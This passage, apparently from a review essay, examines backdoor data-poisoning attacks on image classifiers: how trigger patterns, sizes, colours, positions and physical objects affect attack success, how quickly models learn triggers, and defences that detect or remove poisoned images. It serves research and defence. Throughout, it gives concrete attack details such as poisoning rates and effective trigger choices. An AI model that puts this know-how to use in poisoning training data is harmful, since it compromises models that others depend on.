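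They also found that an effect of this kind doesn't require a fixed set of pixels. It can come from a setting such as grass, which looks different in every photograph. They used photographs of objects in different settings, removed every training image with one setting, and then put back a few from a single class. In five of nine trials, putting back ten images made the model assign significantly more of the other objects in that setting to that class.

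*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) supports the finding about noise with a harder test. It compares a red square with a patch of random noise as triggers for a model that chooses driving actions from images. With 5% of the "gas" examples poisoned, either patch gave the attacker a high degree of control. The researchers reused the same noise throughout because they expected that fresh noise in each image would make a backdoor much less likely.

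### How quickly models learn a trigger

If a consistent trigger is an easy cue, models should learn it before they learn to recognise objects. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested this by poisoning 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks. They tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately during training.

For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean images over the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). For six of the attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs. The exceptions were the sine wave and two of the three feature-space attacks, which use triggers designed around a model's internal features instead of a chosen mark. Those two, feature collision and the latent backdoor attack, slowed the fall but did not prevent it.

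Li and colleagues conclude that the loss falls faster for stronger attacks. Their figures fit this, since the three slower attacks also had the three lowest ASRs. But only feature collision, at 88.5%, was clearly weaker than the rest. The other eight were all between 99.1% and 100%, too narrow a range to show much of a relationship. Li and colleagues provide better evidence by varying one attack. When they raised the poisoning rate of a simple patch from 1% to 5% and 10%, the loss on poisoned images fell faster each time.

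Wu and colleagues used a blended trigger to examine why this happens. Each training image pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Clean images push towards ten different classes, so their pushes partly cancel out. Poisoned images all push towards the same class, so their pushes align more closely and are also larger at the start of training. When only 0.1% of the images are poisoned, though, the poisoned images' combined push is weak, and the model learns the trigger slowly.

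*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a second reason. The researchers gave a network an extra branch for learning shortcuts, alongside its normal deep one. Across eight attacks, the two branches started with about equally strong training signals on both clean and poisoned images. The shortcut branch then fitted the trigger faster, which lowered the loss on poisoned images and left the deep branch with almost no signal to learn the backdoor from. Once any part of a network has learned an easy cue, the rest gets little training signal to learn a better one.

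However, Wu and colleagues found that models learned a small patch more slowly than they learned clean images, although the finished backdoor had a high ASR. They think the patch was too small to survive the random changes, such as cropping, made to each image during training. Li and colleagues left out such changes when they planted their backdoors, which probably explains why their models learned the same type of trigger quickly. How fast a model learns a trigger therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the pattern, and a trigger that is learned slowly can still produce a strong backdoor.

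### Turning learning speed into a defence

Li and colleagues used the difference in speed to train clean models on poisoned data. Removing the images with the lowest loss doesn't work well, because many clean images also reach a low loss after a while. So for the first 20 epochs, their training procedure pushes the loss on an image back up whenever it falls below 0.5. The loss on most clean images then stays near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned images drops so fast that it ends up lower anyway.

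The defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss as suspects and trains on the full dataset for another 60 epochs. In the last 20 epochs, training raises the loss on the suspects and lowers it on everything else, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target label. For a patch on CIFAR-10, all of the suspects were poisoned when the 0.5 rule was used, compared with only 26% without it.

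The defence reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The ASR stayed higher for a blended trigger (16.2%) and for an attack that mixes features of ordinary classes (29.8%). Li and colleagues suspect that blends are harder to isolate because clean images can contain similar patterns.

Wu and colleagues later found larger gaps in the defence when they tested it on Turner's clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. At a 10% poisoning rate, all 500 images it flagged were poisoned, but at 5% none were. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) agrees that models generally learn poisoned images more easily, but notes that some clean images end up with a similar loss, so no fixed cut-off can separate the two groups exactly. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists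 three later defences that build on the idea, including one that isolates poisoned images in several steps to reduce false alarms.

### How much of a trigger the model uses

Fast learning suggests that the cue is simple, even when the trigger is not. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, looked for this cue directly. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, finds the smallest part of an image that will keep a model's output the same. It uses a mask m, with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, and replaces whatever the mask hides with a random colour δ:

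x_m = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ δ

The method then adjusts the mask to make this total as small as possible:

|f(x) − f(x_m)| + a|m| + b·TV(m)

The first term is the change in the model's output, the second is the size of the mask, and the third penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels in the mask. The constants a and b balance the terms.

The masks were large and covered the main object in clean images, but highlighted the trigger in images with small triggers. Huang and colleagues also tried eight attacks that change the whole image, including a blend, a sine wave and a warp. The masks for these were also small, often just scattered pixels, so the models apparently used only a small part of the trigger and of the picture.

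To check this, Huang and colleagues kept the trigger in each poisoned training image only where the mask was above a low threshold and restored the original pixels everywhere else. This left the eight large triggers covering about 40% of the image. They trained new models on these images and tested them with the full triggers. The ASR hardly fell for any attack, and it rose slightly for the sine wave, the warp and feature collision.

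This is good evidence that much of a typical trigger is unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that the pattern is arbitrary, because Huang and colleagues kept the 40% of the image that was most useful to an already backdoored model. A random 40% might have worked less well, and comparing the two would show how much the choice matters.

A defender can also detect poisoned images by flagging those with unusually small masks. Huang and colleagues scored detectors by how often they rated a poisoned image as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing would score 50%. Over 12 attacks, their mask-based detector averaged 96.5% on training images. The loss test from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* averaged 83.6% and scored only 56.7% on the warp trigger. Small masks were therefore more common among these triggers than fast learning was.

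The same method was also applied to an unpoisoned dataset of celebrity faces. For a model that predicts gender, the images with the smallest masks disproportionately showed blond hair and heavy makeup, cues such models are known to rely on. A small mask is therefore a sign of an easy cue, whether an attacker planted the cue or it occurs naturally in the data.

### One attack with two kinds of trigger

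Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, went further and built an attack in which the pattern only carries a code. They aimed to let an attacker using the finished model choose any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the target. They describe the method as "agnostic" to the trigger pattern.

They reduced an existing image classifier's internal description of each image to the 30 features that best separate the classes. They gave each class a 30-bit code, in which a bit is 1 if the class scores above the average of all classes on that feature and 0 otherwise. Similar classes have similar codes, so training the model on an image with one code also helps it learn others.

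The code can take different forms. In the patch version, the bits become black and white squares in the top left corner, covering 3.8% of the image. In the blend version, the image is divided into 30 rectangles, each tinted with one of two colours at 20% opacity. For comparison, Schneider and colleagues also gave each class a random grid of coloured squares with no shared code, either as a patch or as a blend. All four versions used false labels. The ASRs, averaged over all classes, were as follows:

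| Poisoned images | Coded patch | Random patch | Coded blend | Random blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (0.16%) | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 (0.39%) | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 (0.62%) | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

The method is independent of the pattern in the sense that it works with either form, given enough poisoned images, but the number it needs depends heavily on the form. With 2,000 images, the patch works and the blend does not, although the two forms look nearly equivalent in the bottom row of the coded columns.

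The random patches became perfectly effective with 8,000 images, as one would expect if almost any consistent pattern will do. The random blends never worked, although they were just as consistent. This test is unusually demanding because the model has to learn 1,000 triggers from two to eight images each, whereas an attacker with a single target can devote every poisoned image to one trigger.

### Why a list of successes proves less than it seems

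Most patterns in the research literature are there because they worked. If researchers tried 100 patterns and published only the 30 that passed a 90% attack success rate (ASR), readers would see only successes. The real failure rate is unknown, but there are several signs of this selection.

Researchers sometimes search for an effective trigger when designing an attack, as Liu and colleagues did with reflections and Jiang and colleagues did with colour shifts. *DLP* (2024) observes that attackers tend to design triggers that are easy to learn, and gives this as a reason why models learn backdoors faster than their main task. Li and colleagues argue that a trigger has to be easy to learn, or the attack will fail or need many more poisoned images. If so, the fast learning they found in all nine attacks is partly a result of which triggers become known attacks, and it may not hold for patterns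 in general.

Researchers also introduce selection when they choose which attacks to compare. Wu and colleagues limited their benchmark to attacks that were easy to reproduce and were either classics or published at leading venues. Li and colleagues left some attacks out of their tests on traffic signs and ImageNet because they could not reproduce them. These rules are sensible for testing defences, but they remove the fragile triggers that would count against the view. Researchers do find failures when they systematically vary a trigger's colour or position.

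The other weakness is that an ASR near 100% can hide large differences in cost. Li and colleagues measured six attacks on CIFAR-10 at two poisoning rates:

| Trigger | Labels | ASR at 10% | ASR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patch (BadNets) | False | 100% | 99.5% |
| Watermark | False | 100% | 97.1% |
| Blended random pixels | False | 100% | 99.5% |
| Patch that varies by image | False | 100% | 99.9% |
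| Sine wave | True | 99.5% | 62.1% |
| Grid patch with adversarial noise | True | 99.8% | 54.4% |

All six attacks look equally good at 10%, but at 1% the two clean-label attacks lose more than a third of their success, so the labels probably explain more of the gap than the patterns do. Still, clean-label attackers do not act as though any pattern will do. *Checkerboard* lists six clean-label attacks that rely on substitute models, trained trigger generators or other elaborate means.

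The four triggers with false labels are the best evidence in this table for the view. They look nothing alike, yet at 1% they are within three percentage points of one another. One is just random pixels that nobody tuned to succeed, which answers the selection objection. But four triggers is a small sample, and results of 97% to 100% are so close to the maximum that they could hide differences in how many poisoned images each trigger needs. Li and colleagues also report that four of their six attacks were still near 100% at 0.5%, or 250 images, so measuring those differences would require tests with even fewer.

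The choice of trigger did matter in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), which concerns a different kind of model, one that sorts images into groups without using labels. The researchers poisoned 10% of the data with each of three triggers of the same general type. All three attacks worked, but accuracy fell from 89.3% to 83.1% with the weakest trigger and to 73.2% with the strongest, a drop more than twice as large.

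## The case that a trigger is just another feature of the data

A classifier learns a planted square because it helps predict the labels, which is also why it learns to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a trigger is just another feature of the data. They argue that a defender cannot tell a planted trigger from a rare natural feature without making assumptions about how natural images are distributed.

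The argument starts from robust statistics, the study of how to learn from partly corrupted data. In the standard problem, most of the data comes from a known kind of distribution and an adversary chooses the rest. If people's heights follow a bell curve, an entry of four metres is suspicious. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. A dataset might contain 500 pictures with a red square in the corner because an attacker added the squares, or because one camera stamps its pictures that way. The pixels and labels could be identical in both cases.

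### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues support this argument with examples, not a formal proof. In one example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures were then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag it.

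The other two examples need no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball. Earlier research on CIFAR-10 found that adding antlers to pictures of other classes makes models more likely to classify them as deer. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) gives antlers as an example of a natural feature that the detection method Neural Cleanse can wrongly identify as a trigger.

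These examples are not equally convincing. A picture with an added tennis ball does contain a tennis ball, and antlers are good evidence of a deer, so the model's answers are partly justified. A hat is no evidence of a cat, but in that example the researchers planted the hats. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions a better example, in which image classifiers relied on photographers' tags embedded in the pictures. No attacker put the tags there, and they have nothing to do with what the pictures show.

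If the argument is right, every defence depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Some defenders assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Others assume that poisoned images don't help a model classify clean ones, which can be false when the poisoned images are correctly labelled. Still others assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in more images than the attacker can poison. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic because many useful natural features are rare.

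### How to measure a feature's strength

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as a function φ that gives 1 for images that have some property and 0 for all others. The feature's support is the set of training images for which φ gives 1. They then measure how a model's output depends on k, the number of training images with the feature:

g(k) = average of f(z; S′)

The average is over images z that have the feature, and over random subsets S′ of the training data that exclude z and contain exactly k images with the feature. The quantity f(z; S′) is the margin on z of a model trained on S′, meaning the model's score for z's label minus its highest score for any other label. If the margin is positive, the model predicts z's label. For a dirty-label poisoned image, that label is the one the attacker chose.

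The strength of the feature is the change in g when the training data includes one more image with it:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose that an attacker gives pictures with a red square the label "bird", and that the margins are as follows:

| Squares in the training data (k) | g(k) | g(k + 1) | Strength s(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.00 | −5.98 | 0.02 |
| 250 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,250 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |

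With no squares in the training data, "bird" trails the best other label by 6 points. With 250 squares it leads by 1 point, so the backdoor works on a typical picture. Suppose also that a natural feature, such as grass, has a strength of 0.001 at every k. The square is 30 times as strong as grass at k = 250 but weaker than grass at k = 1,250, even though the backdoor is most effective at that point. This is because strength measures how much the next image adds, and by then another square adds nothing.

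Khaddaj and colleagues estimated g(k) in their red-square experiment from 100,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each image and each value of k, they averaged the margin over the models whose half contained exactly k squares but not that image. The margin on poisoned images rose steadily with k. A random half contains about 250 of the 500 squares, and about 95% of halves contain between 228 and 272. The experiment therefore measures strength near k = 250 and provides little evidence about the effect of the first few squares.

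This definition applies equally to a square, a hat or a patch of grass, but it doesn't explain why one feature is stronger than another. The pattern could still matter a great deal by determining that strength, which could explain why the two dirty-label attacks at a 1.5% poisoning rate differed so much in success.

### Looking for the strongest feature

A defender doesn't know in advance which feature to measure. Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest one. If the attacker has poisoned p images and each subset contains a share α of the training data, the assumption is that, for some gap δ > 0 and every other feature with the same number of images:

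s_trigger(αp) ≥ δ + s_other(αp)

They argue that an effective attack must raise the margin from a low value with no poisoned images to a high value with p of them, so the trigger must be strong at some point in between. This doesn't guarantee that it is strong at αp, or stronger than every natural feature. They reply that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to pick out the planted one instead. That is reasonable if the defender only wants to make the model harder to manipulate, but less satisfying if the defender wants the model to keep using antlers and ignore squares.

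To search for the strongest feature, they use datamodels, which approximate the result of training by simple addition. For a given image z, every training image has a weight that represents how much its inclusion raises or lowers the margin on z. The predicted margin is the sum of the weights of the included images. Khaddaj and colleagues estimate these weights from the 100,000 models. They then prove that a feature's strength is approximately the average, over the images z that have it, of:

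(mean weight of images with the feature) − (mean weight of images without it)

Images that share a strong feature raise one another's margins, and the detector looks for the group that does this most. If the trigger is stronger than other features by a large enough amount relative to the approximation error, the best group of size p is exactly the set of poisoned images.

Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so the detector starts with a random group and swaps images in and out until no swap improves it. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images, because the defender doesn't know how many images the attacker poisoned. Images that often end up in the final groups get high scores. The defender removes the 10% of training images with the highest scores and trains a new model.

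Khaddaj and colleagues tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacks with false labels covered two triggers at two poisoning rates:

| Labels | Poisoning rate | ASR without defence | ASR after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.5% | 87.9% | 0.8% |
| False | 1.5% | 50.5% | 1.2% |
| False | 5% | 96.4% | 1.4% |
| False | 5% | 99.2% | 2.3% |
| True, with adversarial noise | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.9% |
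| True, with adversarial noise | 5% | 58.6% | 0.8% |
| True, without noise | 5% | 26.1% | 3.6% |
| True, without noise | 10% | 50.6% | 3.4% |

The detector made every attack ineffective but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Some loss is unsurprising, because the method discards 10% of the data, or 5,000 images, of which at most 750 are poisoned when the poisoning rate is 1.5%. An older defence did slightly better on the first six attacks in the table and reduced accuracy less, but left ASRs of 9.9% and 26.1% on the last two. The new method was therefore clearly better only against clean-label attacks without adversarial noise.

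The researchers also checked the assumption directly, using their knowledge of which images were poisoned. They calculated how strongly the trigger affected each training image and measured how often a poisoned image ranked above a clean one, so guessing would score 50%. The score was at least 97% for seven attacks but only 60.9% for the attack with an ASR of 96.4%. With 5% of the data poisoned, each random half contained about 1,250 poisoned images, which established the backdoor so well that adding more had essentially no effect. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, as in the last row of the invented example.

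Training on random subsets of 30% instead of 50% raised the score to 99.3%, and the ASR of 1.4% in the table depends on this change. A real defender wouldn't know which images were poisoned and might have to try several subset sizes. Each size requires training another 100,000 models, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors even with a small network.

The detector would also remove 10% of a clean dataset, because every dataset has a strongest feature. It finds groups of images that strongly affect one another, but it can't determine whether anyone planted the feature they share.

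The tests also used only small marks, not warps or blends. *BAN* (2024) suggests that the type of trigger could matter, because it found that patches and blends stand out less among a network's internal features than warps and reduced colour depth do. The patch still had an ASR of 99.7%, so a trigger can evidently be very effective without being especially prominent, though prominence in this sense is not the same as strength in Khaddaj and colleagues' sense.

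Newer methods can also trace a backdoor from a suspicious image to the training images responsible. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) gave each CIFAR-10 class its own small black-and-white grid as a trigger and poisoned 50 images per class. Given a triggered test image, its best method found the responsible training images almost perfectly. This supports the idea that images with the same trigger act on the model as a group. However, this task is easier than finding an unknown trigger, because the defender already has an image that contains the trigger.

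### Everyday objects as triggers

If a trigger is just another feature, ordinary objects should work as triggers too. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested this in face recognition with seven everyday objects. No suitable dataset existed, so the researchers had to photograph volunteers with each object. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided this work by using objects that already appear in public datasets.

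They looked for objects that often appear alongside many others. In Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs, jeans appear in pictures of guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas. An attacker can change the label of every picture that contains jeans to the target label, without editing any pixels. They also found other triggers, including chairs and wheels in Open Images, and chain-link fences and doormats in ImageNet.

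Wenger and colleagues also chose classes that rarely appear together, so that the model would not associate some other object with the target label. With ten classes and 20% of the training data poisoned, the results for Open Images were:

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Trigger images given the target label |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 79% | 0% |
| Backdoor, classes often appear together | 58% | 63% |
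| Backdoor, classes rarely appear together | 72% | 68% |

The jeans or wheels differ from one picture to the next, so the models had learned to respond to a kind of object. These backdoors were weaker than those from a fixed patch, even with a fifth of the data poisoned. The variety of the objects is a plausible reason, but the training sets were also small, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. The success rate also depended somewhat on the network, ranging from 61% to 75% across four designs with jeans as the trigger. Four existing defences largely failed against these triggers, as one would expect if the defences rely on triggers looking artificial.

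According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, physical objects can be highly effective triggers but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. *DETOUR* (2026) addresses this sensitivity in an attack on an object detector, a model that both recognises and locates objects, using a mug as the trigger. The attacker includes the mug in the training images at different angles, sizes and positions, so the trained model responds to it across the image and at varying distances. The attack teaches the model to recognise the mug much as it would any other object.

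### Backdoors that nobody planted

Although Wenger and colleagues call their triggers natural, the attacker still plants the rule by changing labels. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for backdoors in models that nobody had attacked. They define a backdoor by its effects, regardless of how it arose: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, one fixed transformation makes it assign a chosen label to most inputs of some class, and a person would still classify the transformed inputs correctly.

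"Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models" examined 56 downloaded models, including 40 image classifiers, and found 315 backdoors that arose in normal training, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the target label for 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. A planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture.

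This is strong evidence that a model with no planted backdoor can behave as if it had one, but weaker evidence that triggers and natural features are the same thing. Tao and colleagues found their patches by optimising them against trained models, so a patch need not resemble anything in the training images. They do attribute natural backdoors mainly to the dataset's composition, but also to the network's design and the training procedure.

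Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues took a similar view in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (January 2026), which covers a large American research programme on backdoors. They wrote that models often develop exploitable weaknesses by learning incorrect shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that these "natural Trojans" blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one.

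### Intent, rarity and arbitrariness

One reply is that planted triggers still differ from ordinary shortcuts because someone adds them deliberately, they are rare, and they have no real connection with the label.

The usual distinction is intent. Tao and colleagues use it to separate injected from natural backdoors, and *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) does the same for models that analyse program code. Intent matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a supplier, but it can't be measured from the images and labels. A person who adds hats to cat pictures as a joke could produce the same files as an attacker. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as records of who supplied the data.

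Inspecting the finished model may not help either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how an attacker who controls the training can plant a backdoor that leaves the model looking exactly like an honestly trained one. Unlike a natural weakness, which anyone can potentially exploit, the backdoor requires a secret key, but a defender can't observe this difference.

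Rarity is easy to measure once somebody has named the feature, by counting the images that have it, but it separates triggers from natural features poorly. Many natural features are rare, and an attacker can choose a common object as the trigger or poison a large share of the data, as Wenger and colleagues did.

**Arbitrariness** is the most useful of the three, and a defender can partly measure it. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigger as a feature that predicts the target label in the poisoned data but should make no difference to the label in the real world. A defender with a second, trusted dataset can check whether the feature predicts the label there too. If 95% of the pictures with hats are labeled "cat" in the suspect data, but only 2% are in the trusted data, the association is specific to the suspect data. The association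 between antlers and "deer" would be strong in both.

This comparison can distinguish a planted trigger from a shortcut that reflects the world, such as water behind waterbirds, but not from an accident of data collection, such as photographers' tags, because those associations would also disappear in the trusted data. The defender also has to know which feature to compare, so the test can only check a suspicious feature that another method has found.

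## The case that the choice of pattern matters

Even if a trigger is just another feature of the data, some features may be much harder to learn than others. Every extra poisoned image and every more noticeable change makes discovery more likely, so attackers have to limit both. If one pattern needs 20 poisoned images and another needs 500, an attacker who can place only 20 will succeed only with the first. On this view, experiments that allow many poisoned images or noticeable changes make patterns look more interchangeable than they are.

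The trigger's visibility to the model explains some failures very well and others poorly. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* gives this kind of explanation for its driving models, in which a patch of random noise worked less well than a red square at low poisoning rates. If visibility alone explained the differences between patterns, any two patterns that stand out equally from natural images should be equally easy to plant.

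### Patch size, colour and position

Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored models for *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (2023). Most of the triggers were square patches. A patch was 4%, 6% or 8% as wide as the image, was black, white or a randomly chosen green, and sat in one of the four corners or in the middle. The attacks used false labels and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%. The researchers repeated every combination five times, with four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet) and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes).

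Patch size made the most difference. With a black patch in the bottom right corner and 1% of the images poisoned, ResNet's ASR rose from 40% to over 90% when the patch grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width. GoogLeNet's rose from about 10% to over 80% in a similar comparison. Abad and colleagues include images from the target class in their ASRs, so about 10% here means the attack failed. They conclude that size contributes more than the poisoning rate. The comparison is fairly even, since patch area and poisoning rate each varied by a factor of four.

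These results do little to weaken the view that the pattern is arbitrary. Size is part of trigger strength, and in Yang and colleagues' linear formula, a pattern's effect grows with its squared length. Widening a patch from 6% to 8% increases its area, and so its squared length, by 78%.

The colour results include a complete failure. On MNIST, black patches in the corners had a low ASR, while white patches in the same places worked. The background of an MNIST digit is already black, so a black patch in the corner changes almost nothing:

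T(x) ≈ x

The poisoned images are then ordinary digits with wrong labels, and no training procedure could learn the trigger from them. A perfectly consistent pattern can therefore be useless, but here it fails only because it isn't visible in the images.

Colour also mattered on CIFAR-10, where the reason is less clear. With 0.5% of the images poisoned and a patch 4% as wide as the image, GoogLeNet's ASR was about 10% for a black patch and almost 90% for a white one. Those two patches were in different corners, but small white patches also did better than black ones when both were in the top right. White may contrast more with a typical corner of a photograph, but Abad and colleagues did not measure the contrast.

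The best position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small patches generally worked less well in the middle, where they overlap the object, and position hardly mattered once the patch was 8% wide. On TinyImageNet, only the middle worked reliably. In the corners, the ASR was usually around 0%, although a large green patch reached up to 40%. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because objects in TinyImageNet are less often centred, but that doesn't explain why patches in the corners fail so badly.

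No colour or position was best in every setting, but an attacker who knows the dataset and the network can gain a lot by choosing them well.

Abad and colleagues also tried WaNet's warp and the noise that differs from image to image, both of which change the whole image. With 2% of the images poisoned, the highest ASRs were 59% for the warp and 90% for the noise, compared with 99% for patches. With 0.5% poisoned, the highest were 12% for the warp and 50% for the noise. The warp worked far better for Nguyen and Tran, who controlled the training and poisoned many more images.

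### How much frozen layers explain

Abad and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet and froze most of the layers, so further training could not change them. In GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet, they retrained only the last layer and some layers that rescale the features. The setting is realistic, because people often adapt downloaded networks this way when they want training that takes little compute, but it limits what a model can learn.

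The last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of the features h(x) that the earlier layers compute:

score(x) = w · h(x) + b

Training can adjust w and b, but h stays essentially fixed. Adding the trigger therefore changes the score by:

w · (h(T(x)) − h(x))

If the frozen layers barely respond to a patch, their output is nearly the same with or without it. That makes it very hard to find weights for the trainable layers that turn the patch into a backdoor without disturbing the network's other predictions. Training a network from scratch can adjust its filters until they respond to the patch.

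Freezing layers did hinder the backdoor in AlexNet. When Abad and colleagues retrained only its last layer, the attack success rate (ASR) was nearly 0%. They then unfroze the network step by step, and the ASR rose sharply once all three final layers could change. But freezing can't be the only reason for AlexNet's resistance, because it still resisted most patches in the main experiments, where they retrained all three layers. VGG ends in three very similar layers and was usually the easiest network to backdoor, even with more of it frozen. The researchers suspect that dropout explains the difference, since it switches off random neurons during training and comes at a different point in the two networks, but they say they are not sure.

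They conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when a network is trained from scratch. *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains* (Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, seems at first to confirm this. The team used two small networks and mentions no frozen layers. With at least 300 falsely labelled poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training data, the ASR was 100% on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, wherever the patch was.

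However, their smallest patch was 4 pixels wide in images 28 or 32 pixels wide, which is at least 12.5% of the width, whereas the largest patch in the 11,120 models was 8%. The higher ASRs may come from the larger patches, the trainable layers or both.

Koffas and colleagues also write that a trigger's shape and pattern "are not crucial", because many different triggers had succeeded in earlier research. But triggers that fail are less likely to be published. Their own experiments can't support the claim either, since they used only squares with randomly generated pixel values.

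*Checkerboard* better tests whether pretraining itself is an obstacle, because every layer of its three ImageNet-pretrained networks could change during training. Those networks reached ASRs of 79% to 85%, and a smaller network trained from scratch on the same poisoned data reached 84%. Pretraining therefore did little to protect these models, so freezing layers is the more likely obstacle for small patches. How much freezing contributes in GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet is unknown, because Abad and colleagues varied the number of frozen layers only in AlexNet. Freezing can't explain why the black patches failed on MNIST, since they would fail in any network.

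### Objects worn on the face

Frozen layers are much less of an obstacle when their features already respond to the trigger. Wenger and colleagues demonstrated this in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, the 2020 study for which they photographed volunteers with everyday objects. They took 3,205 pictures of ten people and retrained only the last two layers of three face recognition networks. A quarter of the training images showed the object and had a false label. The ASRs, averaged over all ten possible target labels, were as follows:

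| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

Six objects that look nothing alike worked almost equally well in the first two networks, but earrings were less effective. Even with 40% of the training images poisoned, their ASR in VGG16 reached only 80%, and clean accuracy fell to 75%. The researchers attributed this to the earrings' position, since the networks relied mostly on features near the centre of the face and were less sensitive to its edges.

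This supports the visibility reply, since the problem was the earrings' position, not their appearance. But an attacker who chooses earrings also chooses the edge of the face, so the two can't be separated in practice. The DenseNet results are less clear. Earrings had a higher ASR than tape in that network, but clean accuracy with earrings was only 63%, so the network apparently learned the trigger at the expense of recognising people.

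A backdoored face recognition network's behaviour carries some information about which object triggers it. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method that lists the most likely triggers for a compromised network. The true trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, was among the top five 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

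### Four kinds of trigger at the same poisoning rate

Patches and worn objects cover part of an image. The 2020 study *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* compared a more varied set of triggers at a fixed poisoning rate: a black square in a fixed place, the same square in a random place in each image, a sine wave at 10% opacity, and a "low-variance" pattern at 50% opacity. The researchers built the low-variance pattern from directions in which the training images differ little from one another.

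They replaced 10% of the target class with triggered images from other classes. This is about 1% of all training images for CIFAR-10 and about 2% for the other dataset, which has photographs of five kinds of flowers. All three networks had already learned ImageNet. The ASRs were:

| Dataset and network | Fixed square | Random square | Sine wave | Low-variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, ResNet-50 | 75% | 64% | 24% | 26% |
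| Flowers, NasNet | 65% | 58% | 18% | 6% |
| Flowers, NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 74% | 61% | 90% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet | 74% | 53% | 63% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet-Mobile | 67% | 43% | 79% | 16% |

Attack success differs greatly between patterns. In NasNet on CIFAR-10, the fixed square succeeded about twelve times as often as the low-variance pattern with the same number of poisoned images. The ranking also changes with the dataset, since the sine wave did best in two of the three CIFAR-10 networks but poorly on flowers. Each figure averages only five or ten runs, one for each target class, so the small gaps may be due to chance.

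The two squares have the same pixels, but the randomly placed one did worse in every row, by 7 to 24 points. They differ in how much their triggered images have in common.

The other columns don't compare the patterns fairly, because the researchers set the opacity of the sine wave and the low-variance pattern just below the level at which the change becomes obvious to a person. This roughly matched the triggers by how noticeable they are to people, rather than by how easily a network can detect them. At higher opacity, both patterns could become much more effective.

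The choice of images to poison can matter as much as the choice of trigger. With the same sine-wave trigger and the same number of poisoned images on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50's attack success rate was 97% when the poisoned images came from all the other classes but 58% when they came from a single class.

### Competition with the real object

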